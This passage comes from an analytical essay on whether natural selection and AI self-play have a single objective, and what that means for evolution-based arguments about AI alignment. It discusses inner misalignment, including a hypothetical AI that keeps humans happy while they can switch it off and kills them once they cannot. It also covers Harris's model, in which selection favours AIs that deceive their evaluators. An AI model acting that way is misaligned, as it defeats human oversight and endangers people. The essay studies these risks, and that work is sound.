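Dieckmann and Ferrière go further and call the conditions for a general optimisation principle "degenerate", in the mathematical sense of infinitely rare. They are describing the space of possible models, so their claim doesn't settle whether evolution has one objective. Games in which rating differences account exactly for every result are infinitely rare in the same sense, yet ratings are still a useful guide to chess players.

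A rough count shows that natural selection has more ways than a zero-sum game to fail to put types in a consistent order. With three types, there are six questions about whether one type could invade a population of another. If each answer were a coin flip, which real answers are not, only 6 of the 64 possible sets of answers, or 9%, would give a consistent order. In a zero-sum game, three of the answers follow from the other three, because if one policy beats another, the second cannot also beat the first. Then 6 of the 8 possible sets, or 75%, give a consistent order.

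Natural selection does worst on the third test. In biology, an *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no rare alternative can invade once the whole population has adopted it. Such a strategy resembles the equilibrium of a game but lacks the guarantee that makes exploitability a good standard in chess. Dieckmann and Ferrière stress that it does best only in the environment it creates and may do badly in others. Evolution by small steps can also lead away from a stable strategy or stop at one that is not stable.

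### Challenges that depend on the population

A fixed standard can still exist in particular cases, and changing rivals may even help a population reach it. *Evolution is exponentially more powerful with frequency-dependent selection* (Kaznatcheev, 2020) builds on the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model of evolution as a form of learning. In Valiant's model, an environment consists of a set of challenges, how often each comes up, and the best response to each. A genotype's fitness is its average performance on these challenges. Kaznatcheev adds other organisms by letting the population influence how often each challenge comes up.

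This is close to the formula for a win rate. The best responses stay fixed, like the rules of Go, and the weights on the challenges change with the population, like the shares of opponents in a pool. A mutant no longer spreads just because it has a higher fixed fitness than the resident type. The two play a game whose payoffs depend on how common each is.

Kaznatcheev then proves that even short bursts of frequency dependence let evolution adapt to Parity, an environment named after a standard problem in computer science. Under Valiant's model, evolution cannot adapt to it in any reasonable time. With frequency dependence, single mutations first take the population to one of a very large number of local peaks, where no further single mutation helps. Pairs of mutations followed by a single one then move it from peak to peak until it reaches the highest.

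The highest peak stays the same throughout, so the environment has a standard of success that does not depend on the population, and the temporary contests help the population meet it. Change therefore need not be aimless when the current objective changes. But the proof covers only an artificial environment and populations with two types at a time, and it does not estimate how often real organisms face anything similar.

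### Differences between a designed game and nature

"Win" and "leave descendants" get the same result on the first test and largely the same result on the second. They still differ, but not in the ways that Sotala's comparison with a reversed reward suggests.

In a program, winning and being reinforced are separate events, and a designer can change the code that connects them so that losing earns the reward. Natural selection has no separate step to change, because a type becomes more common by leaving descendants, and those descendants are also its score. The natural rule is therefore more secure than any designer's, but also less informative. An observer can tell who won a game of Go without knowing what training will do with the result, whereas counting a type's surviving descendants is already a record of what selection did.

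Designed contests can involve living things as well as computer programs. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three strains of *E. coli* that researchers engineered to compete in a cycle. They gave each strain a different toxin, and immunity to the toxin of the strain it was meant to attack. The researchers decided which strain could kill which, much as the inventor of a board game sets its rules, but a strain still succeeded by dividing.

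Evolving populations can also change the rules of the contest, whereas no Go player can alter how stones capture. Bacteria fill their surroundings with toxin, trees change the light that reaches the ground, and a mutation can introduce a weapon against which there was no defence. Outside conditions can change the contest too. Kaznatcheev measured how the growth of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant lung cancer cells depended on the mixture of the two in laboratory cultures. Adding the drug, or removing a kind of non-cancerous cell that grows alongside tumours, switched the cells to a different type of game. One could describe all this as a single larger game with fixed rules, but those rules would have to cover every possible mutation and its effects on the surroundings, and nobody could use them to rank anything.

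Natural contests also rarely have just two players or a fixed total to divide, so the minimax guarantee for chess and Go doesn't extend to them.

Finally, designers can choose a program's opponents. If the program starts losing to its older versions, they can put those versions back into training, which reduced cycling in several game experiments. But a population of bacteria meets only the rivals alive at the time. Once toxin-makers become rare, selection no longer maintains the antidote, even though it would be useful if they returned.

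## What each view implies for arguments from evolution to AI training

Sotala contrasted evolution with AI training to answer an argument about the goals of future AI systems. The argument starts from the claim that natural selection optimised humans for one thing. The three views of the objective differ on whether that claim is true.

### The argument from evolution

Soares's version of the argument, in *A central AI alignment problem*, starts with natural selection optimising apes for inclusive genetic fitness. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They couldn't reason abstractly enough to work out how either affected their genes. Humans can, but they did not start choosing meals and partners on that basis, and they invented condoms. Soares expects that once an AI can master fields far outside its training, such as physics and biotechnology, its abilities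 will similarly carry over to the new situations but its good behaviour will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI site, gives a reason to expect abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can correct. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training criterion in every case tested but departs from it elsewhere. Soares adds that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think, which are compatible with almost any goal.

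Yudkowsky also argues that humans broke with genetic fitness late in their rise. They took up farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, but on his account the break came only later, when technology advanced too fast for natural selection to keep up and many of the conditions that had tied human motives to reproduction failed together. If AI follows the same course, good behaviour in weaker systems will be poor evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

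The 2025 book emphasizes how hard it is to predict a mind's preferences. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can train an AI to behave in chosen ways but will almost certainly fail to give it drives that stay aligned with human well-being in other situations. The AI might come to prefer something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. In Robin Hanson's paraphrase of the main claim, from his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the way a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. This version of the argument requires later conditions to differ from training conditions, but it doesn't require selection to have had a single target.

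### A weak version and a strong one

In the discussion under his essay, Sotala separated two claims that he thought people often confuse. He accepts the weak version, which is that a learned drive persists when circumstances change, even if it no longer has the effects that led selection or training to favour it. Training an AI to pursue a goal in one setting therefore does not guarantee that it will pursue that goal in a very different one.

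Sotala rejects the strong version of the argument from evolution. In that version, selection optimised humans for genetic fitness and they now do things completely unrelated to it, so we should expect an AI to depart from its training goal until its behaviour is practically unrecognisable. This assumes that evolution consistently optimised for one coherent thing. If it didn't, he argues, that would explain modern human behaviour just as well as a departure from fitness would. He also doubts that the departure is so drastic, because most people still want children and birth rates have been falling for only a short time.

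The commenter leogao replied that the weak version is the whole argument and sufficient by itself. Whether evolution had a single objective therefore matters a great deal to the strong version but much less to the weak one.

### If the reward rule is the objective

If a fixed rule is enough to make a single objective, then evolution had one, leaving descendants, and the first premise of the argument's strong version holds. Whether humans have departed drastically from that objective then depends on what the rule counts.

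The rules of Go specify what counts as a win, but life's history so far fits several different rules for counting descendants. Selection may have favoured copies of DNA molecules, or copies of inherited information in any form. These two rules have hardly ever given different counts, because nearly all inherited information has been stored in DNA. They would if people copied their minds into computers. In *The Standard Analogy*, Zack Davis's dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist says this would break the connection with genetic fitness entirely. Under the rule that counts information in any form, it could be an enormous success.

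*The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends something like the broader rule. Many animals could copy their DNA a few extra times in each cell with almost no downside, yet they generally don't, which would be hard to explain if selection rewarded the number of molecules. The essay concludes that fitness is the spread of a trait, not of whatever encodes it. This is a good reason not to count molecules within a body, but it doesn't show whether a simulated person would have the same traits as a living one.

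Whether evolution counts as a success also depends on whether we judge by the species or by individuals. *Evolution Solved Alignment* judges by the species, and argues that the evolution of the human brain has been a success by any reasonable genetic measure because there are now billions of humans. A critic in its comments looked at individuals instead, and argued that people who understand genetic fitness could raise their own by donating sperm or eggs, yet few do so for that reason.

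Both observations are correct, but they bear on different worries about AI. The species' record is somewhat reassuring for a developer who only wants a high score under familiar conditions. A developer who needs the system to keep pursuing that score after conditions change should care more about what individuals want, and the strong version has better evidence on that question.

### If the opponents set the objective

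On the second view, neither natural selection nor self-play has a single objective, at least when a change of rivals changes what works best. Human motives may then reflect many past targets. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* says that selection optimised humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People still want partners, food, friends and health, so by this standard human motives roughly match what evolution selected for.

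However, choosing the targets after seeing the motives can easily make the match look good. A fairer test would list the targets from ancestral conditions alone, then compare them with what people want now. The optimist thinks aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. In Hanson's paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares think ice cream and contraception would have been very hard to predict. Both could be right, since a taste for sweetness is easier to predict than the foods people will invent to satisfy it.

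Even a narrow target can produce something unwanted. The pessimist gives the example of breeders who select the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop and get aggressive hens that make their neighbours less productive. Suppose two hens each lay five eggs a week. If one starts to bully the other and cuts its output to three, the bully becomes the better layer without laying any more eggs, and the farmer's total falls from ten to eight. The rule "keep the best layer" stays the same, but like a win rate it rewards success relative to others.

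The optimist replies that a breeder who thought carefully about the pressures involved would expect such results. For example, a farmer could select whole coops by their total output. Soares grants that people who foresee the difficulties and adjust their training have a better chance than natural selection did, but he is not hopeful about current proposals.

He has also answered the objection that evolution had no definite goal. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* agrees that natural selection can't really be seen as trying to make us optimise any one thing, but argues that this doesn't improve the situation, because humans don't care what evolution might have "wanted" and an AI may care as little about what its designers wanted. A vague target does indeed offer no protection. But if there was no definite target, we can't use human history to measure how far minds tend to stray from one,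 so this reply supports the weak version and undermines the strong one.

The second view also undermines part of Sotala's own case for optimism. He argued that developers, unlike evolution, can optimise an AI for one explicit goal from the beginning, and should therefore expect it to be much more reliably aligned with that goal. But if the opponents set the objective, training against changing opponents doesn't clearly optimise for one goal. His contrast with evolution works better for a program that learns from a fixed set of examples.

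### If the equilibrium is the objective

On the third view, the analogy with evolution is weaker because two-player zero-sum training has a fixed standard of success, exploitability, which nature mostly lacks.

Exploitability measures how well a program plays, which doesn't establish what it is trying to do. KataGo lost almost every game to an opponent trained to defeat it. The natural explanation is that it lacked a skill, but the results alone can't distinguish this from its having a goal other than winning. Suppose a Go program came to prefer certain board shapes, and making those shapes usually won. If an opponent exploited that preference, the program would lose in the same way as one that wanted to win but misread the position.

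Even a program that plays at equilibrium might have got there through habits that happen to leave an opponent no opening. The third view therefore gives designers a stable target but does not establish that the trained system has adopted it. It also covers few of the situations that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, since an AI's dealings with people are rarely a two-player zero-sum game.

### Drives that outlast the conditions that produced them

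A trained system is *inner misaligned* when its goals differ from what its training rewarded. leogao argued that this can happen whether training has one constant objective or many changing ones, because it requires only that a drive had good effects, by the standard of training, under the old conditions and persists under new ones where it doesn't.

Some drives produce predictable behaviour. The drive to blink is so closely tied to one action that it hardly matters whether we call it a goal or a reflex. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't specify what to do, so people reason about how to act on them. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Once people understood how diseases spread, they acted on the same motives as before and eradicated smallpox, using methods that selection had never been able to favour. An outside observer might have thought that humans had suddenly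 acquired a new drive.

leogao applied this to an AI that wants to make tiny metal squiggles, a stock example of a goal with no value to people. While humans can switch it off, it makes them happy because that lets it continue. When they no longer can, it kills them and makes squiggles. Its goal was the same throughout, and only its circumstances changed.

Sotala answered that human values have stayed recognisable. A tribal warrior might despise office life, but we understand why he values courage and power, and he could understand why people would want to destroy a disease. Sotala suggested that we would generally be happy with an AI whose drives carried over to new situations in that way.

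Whether this is reassuring depends on which position in the story is ours. Sotala compares modern humans with their ancestors, who had much the same drives, so it is unsurprising that they would understand one another. But an AI's designers are in the position of the selection process, since they reward behaviour without directly seeing the drives behind it. The persistence of the AI's drives is good news if they resemble human ones from the start, but a problem if the AI has wanted squiggles all along.

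The reply from persistent drives therefore rebuts the claim that a changing objective makes the analogy irrelevant. But it doesn't show how often training produces a harmful drive or how harmful that drive will be. Both depend on the particular system, and the single example of human evolution isn't enough to estimate a rate.

The reply also works only if conditions change faster than training can respond. In self-play, opponents change about as fast as the learner, and training weakens a tactic once it starts losing games. A bad habit is more likely to survive if the games that would expose it never occur or occur only after training ends. Humans are still subject to natural selection, but contraception spread within a few generations, too fast for selection to keep up. The analogy is therefore closest for a system whose situation changes abruptly after training, however often its opponents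 changed during training.

### Whether a game-playing network represents winning

Sotala and leogao both expected AlphaGo to be a collection of situational tendencies, but Sotala also described it as able to optimise directly for its goal. This is partly true by design, since AlphaZero's search compares moves by their predicted results. It is less clear what the network does when it proposes a move without searching.

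Researchers study this with probes, which are simple formulas used to predict something about a position, such as whether a king is in danger, from the numbers inside the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes at successive stages of training and found that the network came to represent many human chess concepts without seeing human games.

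*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used 10,000 Go games with human commentary to test whether probes could predict, from a network's internal activity, when the commentator would mention terms such as "atari", a threat to capture stones. The probes succeeded to a meaningful degree both for a network trained by reinforcement learning and for one trained to imitate people. Such concepts are therefore weak evidence of a drive to win, because a network that only copies human moves has them too.

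Evidence of planning is more relevant. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, without the program's search. They replaced the network's activity on one square with activity from a slightly different position and measured how much its choice of move changed. Replacing the activity on squares involved in good future moves had an unusually large effect. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

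*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same program's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines. How it did so varied considerably with the position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined the network's preferred move after each layer. Play generally improved from layer to layer, but sometimes a middle layer found the solution to a puzzle and later layers replaced it, apparently because they favored safer moves.

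These results count against the idea that the network only matches the current position to a stored response, but they don't establish a general drive to win. A network that learns to predict the moves chosen by a search will benefit from looking ahead whatever goal the search serves, and the overridden solutions look more like competing tendencies than a single goal controlling its play. The 92% figure comes from positions selected for having a clear best line, so it doesn't describe the network's play in general.

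A better test would use positions where the network's usual habits lead it away from the winning move. KataGo's defeats involved positions somewhat like these, and its habits were a poor guide to winning in them. But even from clear evidence that a Go network represents victory, we would learn little about an AI that acts in the wider world. A Go program has few opportunities to pursue anything other than victory, so its training hardly tests which of several possible goals it has learned.

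### How much AI training is not self-play

Language models first learn mainly by predicting text from a collection that, unlike an opponent, doesn't respond to them. At this stage, the reward rule and the current objective are largely the same, as they are for a program that labels photographs. Developers then train the model on people's preferences or on tasks with checkable answers. On the first view, each stage has a new objective because the scoring rule changes. An argument about one exact, constant criterion therefore fits the whole process poorly, even if no opponent is involved.

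The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* also thinks training provides more guidance than evolution does. Natural selection's only feedback on genes is whether they become more common. A language model trains on billions of examples of the desired output, which leaves fewer ways to succeed for the wrong reasons. The pessimist answers that developers then apply reinforcement learning. The optimist thinks this is fairly safe if a small amount of reinforcement only steers abilities that came from text, and if a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. That defence weakens as reinforcement learning supplies more of the abilities.

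Self-play can provide more guidance than natural selection. The result of a Go game carries at most one bit of information, but AlphaZero also learns from the move probabilities from its search. A 200-move game gives it 200 sets of probabilities as well as the result. The amount of detail in the training signal is therefore separate from whether the opponents change, and an analogy with evolution could hold for one but not the other.

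### AI systems that design their successors

A closer parallel with evolution may arise if AI systems design their successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give to its descendants. Fitness depends only on the program, so a change in its rivals does not affect it.

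Even so, average fitness need not rise. Harris derives the equation

change in average fitness = σ² / f̄ + average change from parent to successor,

where f̄ is the average fitness and σ² its variance. In the last term, programs count in proportion to the successors they produce. Suppose that half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection alone raises the average by 0.5. If successors are on average 0.8 less fit than the programs that designed them, the average falls to 1.7 instead. In the extreme case where each program designs exactly one successor, selection has nothing to choose between, and fitness can decline all the way to zero.

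This decline comes from poor design under a constant score, unlike the fall in fertility when trees replaced bushes, which came from a changing population.

Harris also finds conditions under which fitness does reach its maximum. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance, η, of starting a line of "locked" copies of itself. A weaker condition, that each program has at least an η chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees only that long-run growth per generation is at least η times the highest fitness the programs can reach. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, the guaranteed minimum is 0.2.

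High fitness may still be bad for people. If real usefulness and the ability to deceive human evaluators both add to an AI's fitness, selection in the model favors both. Harris suggests that objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, could reduce this danger. But if there is no limit to the harm a program can do, catastrophic outcomes remain possible even at maximum fitness.

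The model leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let them adapt to each other's behaviour or to people's. It therefore can't show what would happen if each generation also had to compete with rivals that were learning to defeat it.
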